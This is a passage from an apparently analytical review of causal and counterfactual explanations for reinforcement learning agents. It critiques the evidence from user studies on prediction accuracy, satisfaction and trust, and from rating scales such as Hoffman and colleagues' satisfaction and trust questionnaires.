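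In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues analysed how much the arrows depend on the chosen threshold. When they raised the required interval from 90 to 95 per cent, five arrows disappeared from a MicroRTS graph. One ran from red barracks to red heavy units, although barracks are the only buildings that produce heavy units. At 99 per cent, three more arrows disappeared, including both arrows between blue heavy and blue ranged units, the pair behind the production trade-off in their worked example. They advise readers to treat arrows that disappear in this way as weaker evidence. The barracks arrow suggests that a strict threshold also removes relations that certainly exist.

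### The stability test in the 2025 survey

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues test a different property, which is whether similar situations receive similar explanations. They train a neural network f to predict the next state from the current state s and the action a. Each feature's importance is the average size of the change in the prediction when that feature changes slightly:

Iᵢ = E[ |∂f(s, a) / ∂sᵢ| ]

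They then measure how much these scores vary between neighbouring states. The variance was 0.003 in CartPole, compared with 0.076 for random attribution, and 0.023 in LunarLander, compared with 0.074. These are reductions of 96 and 68 per cent, which average to the survey's headline figure of 82 per cent. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues conclude that causal explanations are "more trustworthy and actionable than correlational alternatives".

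The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. It included only random attribution, not a correlational method. It also had no human participants, so it didn't test whether people would trust the explanations or act on them.

The random attribution baseline was probably a set of random scores. Its published variances are close to 1/12 (about 0.083), the variance of numbers drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1. The survey describes the baseline as giving every feature uniform importance, but scores that were always equal would have zero variance, and the baseline would have won the stability comparison. Almost any systematic procedure is more stable than random scores. A program that answered "pole angle" in every situation would be perfectly stable without examining the agent.

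Stability is still useful, because a user could do little with explanations that changed completely between two nearly identical moments. But stability isn't evidence that an explanation is true.

The survey reports two other results in support. The network's predictions of the next state had a correlation of 0.9997 with the actual values in CartPole and 0.994 in LunarLander. But the state changes little from one step to the next, so a forecast of no change would probably also correlate strongly. The importance scores also agreed with physics, ranking the pole's angle first in CartPole and horizontal position first in LunarLander. However, the formula for the scores contains the network that predicts the environment and not the policy. The policy affects the scores only through the states and actions over which the program averages. An agent that pushed the cart left and right at random,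 ignoring the pole, could easily get the same ranking.

### Describing the environment and describing the policy

The main objection to using such models to explain an agent is that a model can correctly describe how actions affect the environment and still misrepresent why the policy chose them.

Causal methods can be very good at identifying the dependencies in an environment. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu and colleagues built a simple environment with misleading correlations and known causal dependencies. Their method identified these dependencies with 99.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.0 per cent for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0 per cent for relying on the network's influence weights without independence tests. In the StarCraft mini-game, the version without independence tests also produced nonsense, such as the claim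 that supply depots naturally increase with time. These results are good evidence that independence tests remove false dependencies from a model of the environment, but they do not measure whether the agent's policy uses the dependencies that remain.

Another experiment by da Costa Cunha and colleagues shows how far the two accounts can diverge. They trained a CartPole agent on the usual four physical measurements and eight extra features that hinted at the best action. The agent scored 416 with these hints and 15 when they replaced the hints with noise.

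The hints had no effect on the cart or the pole, so a perfect model of the physics would give them no weight. An explanation based on that model would be that the agent pushed the cart to keep the pole upright. This would accurately describe what the push did but omit the agent's dependence on the hints, which a developer would most need to know about. The survey's own explanation test used CartPole without the hints, so this problem could not arise there.

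Task prediction might miss the problem too. While the hints agree with the pole's physical measurements, a program that uses only those measurements can predict nearly every move of an agent that follows the hints. Only changing the hints without changing the pole would show that the agent follows the hints.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) draws the corresponding distinction for models that write out their reasoning before acting. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness from recorded behaviour. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the written reasoning be a step in producing the action, and to check it researchers must change that reasoning in controlled ways. By this standard, all the forecasting scores above concern behaviour.

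Kekić and colleagues come closer to an interventional test by requiring their simplified model to respond to interventions in approximately the same way as the original system. This requirement is stricter than forecasting actions in recorded games. They prove that for one class of nonlinear models there is a unique solution that matches the original system exactly. But they intervene on the actions and observe the total reward, so their model explains which changes in behaviour make the agent succeed or fail. Finding out why the policy chose an action would require intervening on what the agent observes, for example by scrambling the CartPole hints and checking whether its next move changes.

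### When a model of behaviour is enough

Zhang and colleagues accept much of this objection, since they offer their graphs only as "human-interpretable causal surrogates", simpler models that stand in for the policy's behaviour.

That is sufficient for some purposes. Someone playing alongside an agent needs to know what it will do next, so a surrogate that predicts this reliably is useful regardless of how the neural network makes its decisions. Another possible use is formal verification, which means proving that a system can never do certain things. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) gives the example of VIPER, a method that makes such proofs easier by extracting decision trees from well-performing agents. But the proof applies only to the tree, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to run the tree instead of the network or prove separately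 that the two always agree.

Surrogates are less dependable for finding faults, because faults often appear in situations that are rare in the recorded games. According to the same paper, explanations based on a limited set of recordings typically come with no formal measure of how well they apply to new situations. A surrogate for the CartPole agent that attributed every move to the pole could appear highly accurate on the training games. Its forecasts would start to fail only when the hints turned to noise, and by then the agent would be failing too.

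## Experiments on understanding and trust

A causal model may predict an agent's moves even if people learn nothing from it. To test whether people learn from its explanations, researchers have to give the explanations to some people and withhold them from others. Madumal and colleagues ran such an experiment with their StarCraft II agent. They hypothesized that causal explanations help people understand the agent's strategy, and that people who understand the strategy trust the agent more. Their results support the first hypothesis but not the second.

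### Predicting the agent's next move

The researchers recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and divided them into four groups of 30. One group received the causal explanations described earlier, with the relevant part of the graph. Another received a more detailed version whose graph also included the agent's smallest actions. A third received "relevant variable" explanations, an older method that produces sentences such as "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P". The last group only watched the agent play.

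After learning to tell the agent's actions apart, participants watched five 15-second clips. Those who received explanations could ask as often as they liked why the agent had taken one action or not taken another. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. In four of these, the behaviour followed a causal chain from the earlier clips, but with different numbers. In the other four, participants had to combine chains from different clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none, so the maximum score was 16.

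The causal group scored 10.90 on average, the detailed causal group 10.20, the relevant-variable group 8.97 and the group without explanations 8.53. The table compares the groups in pairs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

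| Comparison | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Causal over no explanation | 2.40 | 0.006 |
| Causal over relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal over no explanation | 1.67 | 0.097 |
| Detailed causal over relevant variables | 1.23 | 0.316 |
| Causal over detailed causal | 0.73 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables over no explanation | 0.43 | 0.930 |

These figures come from the published comparison table. Madumal and colleagues swap the p-values of the two significant results in the accompanying text, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

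A participant who answered "I don't know" to all eight questions would have scored 8, and people without explanations did little better. Hardly anyone chose that answer, however, and when the researchers rescored it as wrong, no group's average fell by more than 0.1. The scores are therefore roughly twice the number of correct predictions, so people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight right, compared with 4.2 for people without any. The gain is a little over one question, and the margin of error puts it between about a quarter of a question and two questions.

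This is good evidence that the causal explanations helped, but it doesn't show which part of them helped. They also named the agent's goal and contrasted the chosen action with an alternative, while the relevant-variable sentences did neither. The detailed version contained at least as much causal information as the simpler one, but its advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant. Perhaps the extra detail made it less helpful, although the difference between the two causal groups was not significant either.

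Within the causal group, people who asked more questions did not score significantly higher. One would expect them to if they were learning from the answers, but with 30 people, only a fairly strong relationship would have been detectable. Participants' self-rated StarCraft experience did not predict their scores either.

The same team tried again with 90 new participants in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, where the explanations also include the later action that the current one makes possible. In the first of three scenarios, which was adversarial, the agent tries to destroy an enemy base, as in the earlier experiment. In the rescue scenario, it must find a missing unit and fly it home. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each control part of the map and must construct a series of buildings together, so the question became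 "What would you do next?"

Every participant took part in all three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation (or none) in each. Each scenario had four questions, and each question offered three possible actions and an "I don't know" option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
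| Collaborative | 46 | 50 | 81 |

(One published comparison gives 50 instead of 53 for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, but the test statistics match 53.)

The middle column in effect repeats the 2020 experiment, with a weaker result. Causal explanations beat no explanation by 15 percentage points in the adversarial scenario (p = 0.019), but that test treats the 120 answers in each condition as independent, although each person gave four of them. A test that compares people's scores gives p = 0.056, just short of significance. The leads in the other two scenarios, nine and four points, were not significant. The original causal explanations may therefore help less outside the game the team first designed them for.

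Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario. The results therefore fully support the abstract's claim of "improved outcomes over three scenarios" for only one of its two baselines, no explanation.

Part of the gain may come from the match between the explanation and the test. A distal explanation gives an action that the agent is likely to take later, and in the test participants had to predict the agent's next action. The test clips were new, so participants could not just repeat what they had read, but they had practised thinking about the agent's future actions. Better predictions help someone who has to work alongside the agent, but it is less clear that these participants understood the agent's reasons better.

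Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL on only eight people, all experts who had played strategy games for more than seven years. The experts first wrote down the causal relations they noticed in a MicroRTS game and compared their lists with the learned graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions under two conditions. In one, they saw the local causal graph for that moment of the game. In the other, they saw SHAP values, which score how much each feature contributed to a model's output, and could look back at earlier moments. Each expert answered different questions under the two conditions. All eight answers were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight with SHAP values.

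These totals suggest that each expert answered one question per condition. If so, four experts were right only with the graph, and none were right only without it. If the two displays were equally useful, there would still be a one in eight chance that all four did better with the same display. Zhang and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that the study was too small for statistical comparisons.

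What the results show depends on the questions asked. One of the two published examples asks which of the agent's own unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. An expert could answer it by finding the right arrow in the graph, so it tests how well people read the graph. The other is a better test of prediction because it asks which of eight plans the agent will follow to counter the enemy's heavy units.

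### Recognising why an agent failed

People may also need to know why an agent went wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that show what the world should have looked like for the agent to do what the user wanted.

The pictures come from a world model, a neural network that learns how actions change the agent's surroundings. An ordinary world model runs forwards: it takes the current situation and an action and predicts what comes next. Singh and colleagues trained a second model to run backwards. To explain why the agent didn't take the action the user wanted, the program carries out two steps:

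1. The forward model predicts the situation that the wanted action would have led to.
2. The reverse model takes that situation and the wanted action, and generates a picture of the situation that should have come before.

The method produces counterfactuals about the agent's choice, but not causal explanations of the StarCraft kind, because it has no graph of variables and no equation for each variable. As described, the procedure does not show the generated picture to the agent to check that the agent would act differently. It relies instead on the reverse model having learned from the same experience as the agent.

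In the experiment, agents had to make coffee in a two-dimensional world resembling the game Minecraft. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. To make each agent inflexible, the researchers trained it in a kitchen that never changed. They then removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed.

The study randomly assigned 70 people to a treatment group of 37 and a control group of 33. Everyone saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. The treatment group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a one in sixteen (about 6 per cent) chance of being right.

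| Change to the kitchen | Correct with explanation (%) | Correct without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| Essential object moved | 86.5 | 33.3 |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2 | 27.3 |
| Essential object removed | 83.8 | 42.4 |
| All four scenarios | 64.9 | 26.5 |

All of these differences are statistically significant and larger than the gains from causal explanations in the StarCraft experiments, which were at most about 15 percentage points. Distal explanations gained 35 points in the collaborative scenario, close to the overall gain here. The explanations helped people recognise the cause of the failure, as the researchers had predicted.

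The task suited the explanation unusually well, though. Participants could spot the difference between a picture of the kitchen as it was and a picture of the kitchen as the agent expected it without thinking about the agent. The control group had no picture of the original kitchen. Giving it one would have shown how much of the benefit came from the agent's expectations and how much from seeing the room before the change. The cause was also always an object in the kitchen, so nobody had to consider whether the reward function or the training was at fault.

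### Satisfaction and mental effort

In the 2020 StarCraft experiment, participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale after each of the five clips. The table shows how much the causal group's average rating exceeded that of each of the two comparison groups, with p-values in brackets.

| Rating | Lead over no explanation | Lead over relevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 (0.061) | 0.87 (0.012) |
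| Sufficient detail | 0.75 (0.039) | 1.01 (0.002) |
| Satisfying | 0.63 (0.082) | 0.74 (0.029) |
| Helps understanding | 0.33 (0.497) | 0.40 (0.316) |

Causal explanations scored significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations on three of the four satisfaction ratings, but significantly higher than no explanation on only one. On all four, people who read relevant-variable explanations were slightly less satisfied than people who got no explanation. Comparing a new explanation only with a poor one may therefore make it look more effective than comparing it with no explanation would.

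As the last row shows, people with causal explanations did not report significantly better understanding, even though they predicted the agent's moves better. This is surprising, because the prediction test was meant to measure understanding. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so people in the control group may not have realised how much they were missing.

The team compared how many participants gave distal and causal explanations the top mark of five. In the collaborative scenario, about twice as many gave it to distal explanations as to causal ones. For example, 40 per cent gave distal explanations the top mark for completeness, against 20 per cent for causal ones. In the adversarial scenario, only the rating for sufficient detail differed significantly, and in the rescue scenario none did. Satisfaction was clearly higher only in the collaborative scenario, which was also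 the only one where distal explanations led to significantly better answers than causal ones. The team suggests that people rate an explanation highly when they feel they understand the agent.

In the coffee experiment, both groups rated the "error report" they had received, which included generated pictures only for the treatment group. The treatment group was significantly more satisfied (p ≈ 0.004) and reported a significantly lower mental load on a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt (p ≈ 0.0001). Both results also supported Singh and colleagues' hypotheses. The pictures did not slow people down, as the treatment group took 3.55 minutes per scenario on average, compared with 3.68 minutes in the control group.

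The eight experts who used CausalXRL gave the local graphs average ratings between 4.38 and 4.63 out of 5 for understanding, satisfaction and sufficient detail. The global graph, which summarises all the recorded games, received between 3.75 and 4.50, with the lowest rating for sufficient detail. One expert pointed out that it did not show the direction of the effects. The loop between heavy and ranged units in a local graph at first confused the same expert, who recognised it as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained it. Users without an experimenter to help them might find the graphs harder to follow than these experts did. The experts did not rate the SHAP display on the same questions, so there is no baseline for comparison.

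### Reported trust

The second hypothesis of the 2020 experiment concerned trust. After the prediction tasks, participants rated on five-point scales how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. The causal group tended to give high ratings, but the groups did not differ significantly on any of the four measures.

Madumal and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that the impact on trust "is not statistically significant". But in the abstract they list understanding, satisfaction and trust, and then claim that causal explanations "perform better on these measures" than two baselines. Anyone who reads only the abstract will think the experiment showed an increase in trust.

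The null result doesn't rule out an effect of causal explanations on trust, because the experiment could easily have missed an increase of a third of a point on a five-point scale. An experiment with 30 people per group has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance after correcting for comparisons among four groups. Ratings on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation of about one point, so that difference is roughly 0.7 points.

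Madumal and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the trust ratings. One is that people may need to interact with an agent for longer before they trust it, which is plausible because the participants only watched short clips. The other is that "perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If so, the ratings were appropriate, because understanding a poor player better gives people no reason to trust it more. An experiment with only one agent can't show whether an explanation failed to build trust or helped people see that they shouldn't trust the agent.

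Singh and colleagues did find that participants in the coffee experiment who had seen the generated pictures reported significantly more trust, measured by their responses to eight statements (p = 0.034). This is the weakest of the four results. As a precaution, researchers testing four hypotheses often divide the threshold of 0.05 by four, which gives 0.0125. The results on causes of failure, satisfaction and mental load would pass this stricter test, but the result on trust would not.

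The result is also odd because these participants had watched the agent fail in all four scenarios. If they meant that they trusted the agent more, the explanation had raised their trust despite those failures. That might still be reasonable, since someone who learns that the agent works only in an unchanged kitchen could sensibly trust it there and nowhere else. But a general trust rating doesn't record where the person would rely on the agent.

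Participants may have been thinking of the tool that produced the error reports rather than the agent. They had just used it, and one of the statements was "I am wary of the tool". It would make sense for them to trust the reports with pictures more, since those helped people find the right answer far more often. The hypothesis, however, was about trust in the agent.

The same problem is more pronounced in the study of CausalXRL. The eight experts gave the local graphs high marks for trust, but Zhang and colleagues worded all three statements around the explanations:

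| Item | Content of the statement | Average rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | The agents will act in accordance with the explanations | 4.38 |
| Predictable | The explanations make it possible to anticipate the agents' next moves | 4.00 |
| Reliable | The explanations are consistent with the agents' strategies | 4.75 |

An expert could fully agree with all three statements about an agent that plays terribly, as long as the graph shows how it will play. The ratings are therefore closer to a judgement of the graph's accuracy than to trust in the agent. The experts also rated only the local causal graphs, so it is unknown how SHAP values would have scored. One expert said that the directed links gave more confidence in predicting the agent than SHAP did, which is encouraging but is only one person's comment.

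It is difficult to test whether understanding leads to trust, even when both increase. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study outside reinforcement learning, people reported better understanding and more trust when they saw visual explanations with text written by a language model than when they saw the visual explanations alone. A statistical analysis was consistent with the text raising trust by improving understanding. But the researchers measured how well people felt they understood without varying it independently, so they caution that the analysis doesn't establish a causal mechanism. Fluent text might instead lead people to rate everything more favorably.

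*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* raises a similar doubt about a 2016 experiment by Wang and colleagues on human-robot teams. Because participants reported their own trust, it was unclear whether the increase in trust came from actually understanding the system. The paper's own experiment measured prediction and satisfaction, not trust, so it can't settle this question for causal explanations.

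### Choosing between agents of known quality

To test whether trust is calibrated, researchers need agents whose quality they know and a decision that depends on telling those agents apart. *ReShap* (2026), which presents a method for making policies easier to interpret, includes a "trust calibration task" in which people watch pairs of clips and rate on a five-point scale how much they trust each agent's decisions. One agent follows the original policy and the other follows an interpretable substitute. Despite the task's name, these ratings would measure calibration only if the researchers also checked whether the more trusted agent was the better one.

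*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) came much closer to a real test. The researchers trained three agents to play the video game Pacman with different reward functions. One used the game's normal scoring, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for every step in which no ghost killed it. The researchers let each agent play 50 games and recorded its score and survival time.

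The explanations in this experiment are visual counterfactuals. For a given moment in the game, an image generator produces a similar picture in which the agent is meant to choose a different action. Suppose an agent avoids the shortest route to a pill. If the altered picture differs only in that a ghost is gone, the viewer can infer that the agent was avoiding the ghost. The generator learns to turn pictures associated with one action into pictures associated with another, without using a causal graph. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about causal explanations, but it is an example of a better way to test trust.

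Participants had two tasks. In the first, they saw five moments from each agent's games and chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy, earning one point for each agent they got right. In the second, they compared the agents in pairs and decided which one should play on their behalf, once to score as many points as possible and once to survive as long as possible. Two agents survived almost equally long, so the researchers left out their survival comparison and scored the other five. An agent that is good at one goal may be bad at the other, so participants could do well only by trusting the right agent for each goal.

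The visual counterfactuals helped people understand the agents' strategies, roughly doubling the score on the first task from 0.80 out of 3 without explanations to 1.65 (p = 0.001). Counterfactuals generated by an earlier method led to a score of 1.18. On the second task, choosing an agent, the groups did not differ significantly. The test looked only for an improvement over no explanation, so its p-value of 0.85 suggests that people with the new pictures did slightly worse, if anything.

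Huber and colleagues think that participants lacked the necessary knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will also collect more points, but in Pacman an aggressive agent can score more by hunting blue ghosts. Knowing that an agent avoids ghosts is therefore not enough without also knowing whether this raises its score. The team reports the same pattern for an earlier experiment with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the agent. A causal chain that ends in the rewards might supply some of the missing knowledge, but it would have to include how much each outcome is worth, and the StarCraft explanations omit these values.

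Two features of the experiment make it hard to know how far the null result extends. The researchers had calculated that they needed 28 people per group to detect an effect of 0.7, but after exclusions only 23 remained in the group with the new pictures, and 30 in the group without explanations. Participants who were offered explanations were also excluded if they never looked at one. Those who remained may therefore have been more diligent than the group without explanations, which should have helped them on both tasks.

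The pictures were also often wrong. When the researchers fed them back to the three Pacman agents, the agents switched to the intended action in only 46 to 59 per cent of cases. People learned something about the strategies even though about half of the pictures failed this test. Better pictures might have improved people's choices as well, but would not have removed the main obstacle Huber and colleagues identify, which is ignorance of the game.

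Participants did not enjoy the explanations either. On the first task, people who received no explanation gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from people who saw pictures from the earlier method. The group that saw the new pictures learned the most about the agents, but a test for higher satisfaction than with no explanation gave a p-value of 0.996, which indicates that satisfaction was lower. Several people complained of visual glitches, and Huber and colleagues suspect that interpreting the pictures took extra mental effort.

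## How people judge the quality of an explanation

Anyone who judged the Pacman explanations by satisfaction alone would have rejected the ones that taught people the most. Yet Gyevnar and Towers observe that most researchers who test explanations on people rely on ratings, and that many follow the recommendations in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018).

### The satisfaction and trust scales

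Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Users fill in a satisfaction scale after working with the system and receiving explanations. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish satisfaction from explanation goodness, which independent researchers judge with a yes-or-no checklist.

The satisfaction and trust scales each have eight statements, which participants rate from 5 (agree strongly) to 1 (disagree strongly).

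| | Satisfaction with the explanation | Trust in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From it, I understand how the tool works | I am confident in the tool and feel that it works well |
| 2 | It is satisfying | The tool's outputs are very predictable |
| 3 | It has sufficient detail | The tool is very reliable, and I can count on it to be correct all the time |
| 4 | It seems complete | I feel safe that I will get the right answers when I rely on the tool |
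| 5 | It tells me how to use the tool | The tool is efficient because it works very quickly |
| 6 | It is useful to my goals | I am wary of the tool |
| 7 | It shows me how accurate the tool is | The tool can do the task better than a novice |
| 8 | It lets me judge when I should trust the tool and when I should not | I like using the tool for making decisions |

Agreement is favorable for every statement except the one about wariness. The published form numbers the answers to that statement in the same order as the others, so researchers have to reverse that score before adding the scores together.

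A high score on the trust scale is different from calibrated trust. A participant who overrules an unreliable agent's bad decisions and accepts its good ones should disagree that the agent is correct all the time, and might well agree that they are wary of it. Both answers lower the score, even though the participant is relying on the agent as sensibly as possible.

The eighth satisfaction statement comes closest to measuring calibrated trust, but it records only whether people believe they can judge when to trust the tool. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later version of the same work, omits this statement. The paper also criticises the idea of calibration for treating trust as a single state that settles at an ideal value. People usually trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others, and a single total score can't show this.

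The trust scale also assumes that participants have considerable experience with the tool. Hoffman and colleagues recommend giving the scale repeatedly to see how trust changes. The StarCraft II experiment met neither condition because it used short clips and collected a single trust rating.

The evidence that the scales work is thin. At a meeting sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, 35 people rated each of nine candidate statements as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the team dropped it. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of familiar technology, such as a car's cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of significance (p < 0.08). The published scale has eight statements, each scored up to 5,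 for a maximum of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. Hoffman and colleagues inferred the trust scale's quality from its overlap with older scales and didn't test it themselves.

The bad explanations in that test were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The result suggests that people can tell a careful explanation from a visibly poor one, but a well-written false explanation would be much harder to detect. For example, participants would have no reason to give a low rating to the usual StarCraft explanation for building a supply depot, even if the agent had built it for some other reason.

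*Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is fragmentary or wrong. It adds that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems, and that asking them to explain such a system can correct this.

### What people put in their own explanations

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, from the team behind the StarCraft explanations, reports a study in which 30 participants wrote their own explanations. Ten first watched the agents play without any explanation, ten received relevant-variable explanations and ten received causal ones. Everyone then saw new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action and wrote an explanation of any length. Eight rounds produced 240 explanations, which the researchers divided into fragments and labelled by theme.

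The most common themes were the agent's actions and features of its situation, such as how many supply depots it had. Future actions came third. One participant, for example, wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack. People also mentioned short-term objectives, the overall goal, numbers and their own uncertainty. People in all three groups used causal language, including the group that had only watched.

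These results favour a short causal chain that includes the next step. The minimally complete explanation of Madumal and colleagues gives the immediate reason and the goal, but no later action. One sentence could cover the three most common themes: the agent is building a supply depot because it has only one, and with more depots it can train more units. It also includes a number, which the original StarCraft explanation left out.

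The study doesn't show how long the causal chain should be, because the researchers counted themes, not causal steps. People may also want to read different explanations from the ones they write. Participants had just predicted the agent's next action, which could easily have prompted them to write about the future. The later experiment with 90 people is a better test of whether readers value explanations that include future actions. Including them clearly increased satisfaction only in the collaborative scenario.

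Designing explanations for developers from these themes alone would be risky. Players can see depots and soldiers, so they write about those rather than the discount factor or reward values that a developer might need to check.

### Faithfulness and perceived usefulness

An explanation can have the content people expect and still misdescribe the agent. *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents, using computer tests and human participants. According to the abstract, the computer tests revealed "issues of faithfulness" in the causal explanations. The abstract doesn't identify the causal method or describe the problems, so it is unclear whether they affect any of the methods discussed earlier. Still, the finding is another reason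 to doubt that causal explanations are faithful merely because they come from a causal model.

Human participants' judgments of usefulness differed between predicting an agent's behaviour and understanding it. The abstract doesn't report a ranking of the three types or the number of participants. But if the purpose matters, researchers learn little from asking people whether an explanation was useful unless they also specify what it was useful for.

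### Ratings compared with performance

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that satisfying explanations help users understand a system better, which leads to better performance and appropriate trust. If this were reliably true, researchers could use a questionnaire as an easier substitute for a performance test. The StarCraft II results cast doubt on the hypothesis. Three other earlier experiments also suggest that a questionnaire would be a poor substitute, although none of the three used explanations derived from an explicit causal model.

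In the largest study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about short descriptions of imaginary people, with advice from a virtual agent. The study did not involve reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote the advice and made it wrong on five of the 14 main questions. Participants received one of seven types of explanation, or none. When the advice was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

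Participants then rated the agent's explainability on 30 statements, for a total score of 30 to 210. They rated their trust in the agent on a separate questionnaire.

| Type of explanation | Average explainability rating | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (what would have to change for another answer) | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
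| Relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Percentage of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Counterfactual explanations scored significantly higher for explainability than no explanation (p = 0.012). But the groups did not differ significantly in trust, number of correct answers, or how often they accepted the agent's advice, whether right or wrong. With about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

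Oddly, the group without explanations gave a rating well above the midpoint of 120, even though the questionnaire included statements such as "The explanations were useful". These participants may have been rating the advice itself.

Silva and colleagues also found that people who gave higher explainability ratings tended to report more trust, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between explainability ratings and correct answers was only 0.15, so the ratings accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in correct answers.

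Silva and colleagues write that the link between explainability ratings and trust "confirmed the intuition that an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy". A correlation between two questionnaires is weak support for this, since some people may rate everything generously. Comparing the randomly assigned types of explanation is a better test of whether explanations build trust, and the types with higher explainability ratings did not produce significantly more trust.

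The second experiment, reported in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), did involve reinforcement learning. The researchers showed 231 people the policy of a simulated self-driving car on a highway. The policy was a decision tree, so the researchers could describe the car's actual decision process instead of an approximation. Participants saw it as a tree, text, modified text or a program made of if-else statements. They predicted the car's next few actions before and after seeing the explanation, and said how confident they were.

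Participants rated the text as significantly more usable than the tree (p < 0.05), but they predicted the car's behavior significantly better with the tree (p < 0.001). Every version described the same policy, so differences in faithfulness can't explain this. Text may be more comfortable to read, while a tree makes it easier to find the rule for a particular situation. The results also depended on participants' experience with computer science and on whether they had first watched the car crash.

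Differences in format complicate comparisons between causal explanations and other kinds. The StarCraft programs turn their causal chains into sentences, and people might prefer those sentences to a chart or a table of scores because of the format. Researchers would have to present both explanations in the same format to find out whether the causal content made the difference.

The third experiment comes from Pierson's master's thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, which is related to a journal article, *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024). The 232 participants received a video summary of two agents playing Ms. Pacman, an explanation built from data about that play, or both. They had to predict the agents' next moves, identify the regions that mattered to the agents and the risks the agents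 faced, and assess the agents' overall ability.

The explanations built from data led to more correct answers, although which explanation helped most depended on the context. Participants' reported trust in an assessment did not directly correlate with their performance. "Trust" here probably means confidence in a judgement about the agent rather than trust in the agent itself. Still, researchers could not have used reported trust to tell who had understood the agents. Pierson concludes that future experiments should measure trust and effectiveness separately.

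### Objective measures and the case for keeping ratings

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. Ratings may depend on who the participants are and how researchers word the questions. Gyevnar and Towers say that researchers often use Hoffman and colleagues' scales without a grounding in survey design, then claim success based on high ratings without testing the explanation on its intended audience or for its intended purpose.

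Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect human behaviour. For people who work alongside an agent, they suggest measuring the team's score, how long the task takes, and how often the person and the agent get in each other's way, for example by attempting the same sub-task. These outcomes matter more in practice than a satisfaction score. A team can also do well without any explanation, so an experiment needs a comparison group that receives none. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including such a group in every study. The StarCraft II and Pacman experiments had one, but the test of CausalXRL did not.

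An explanation can also change people's behaviour for the worse. Silva and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were more likely to agree with a decision-making tool when it gave an explanation, even if the tool was wrong. Such an explanation is highly actionable but harmful. Researchers therefore need to check whether people's decisions improved, for example by using Gyevnar and Towers' measures of accuracy and team performance.

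Objective tests also restrict what an explanation may contain, because it can't reveal what participants are asked to predict, such as the agent's next action or its goal. StarCraft explanations normally end with the goal, so researchers would have to remove that part before testing goal prediction, and they would then be testing a different explanation from the one users would receive.

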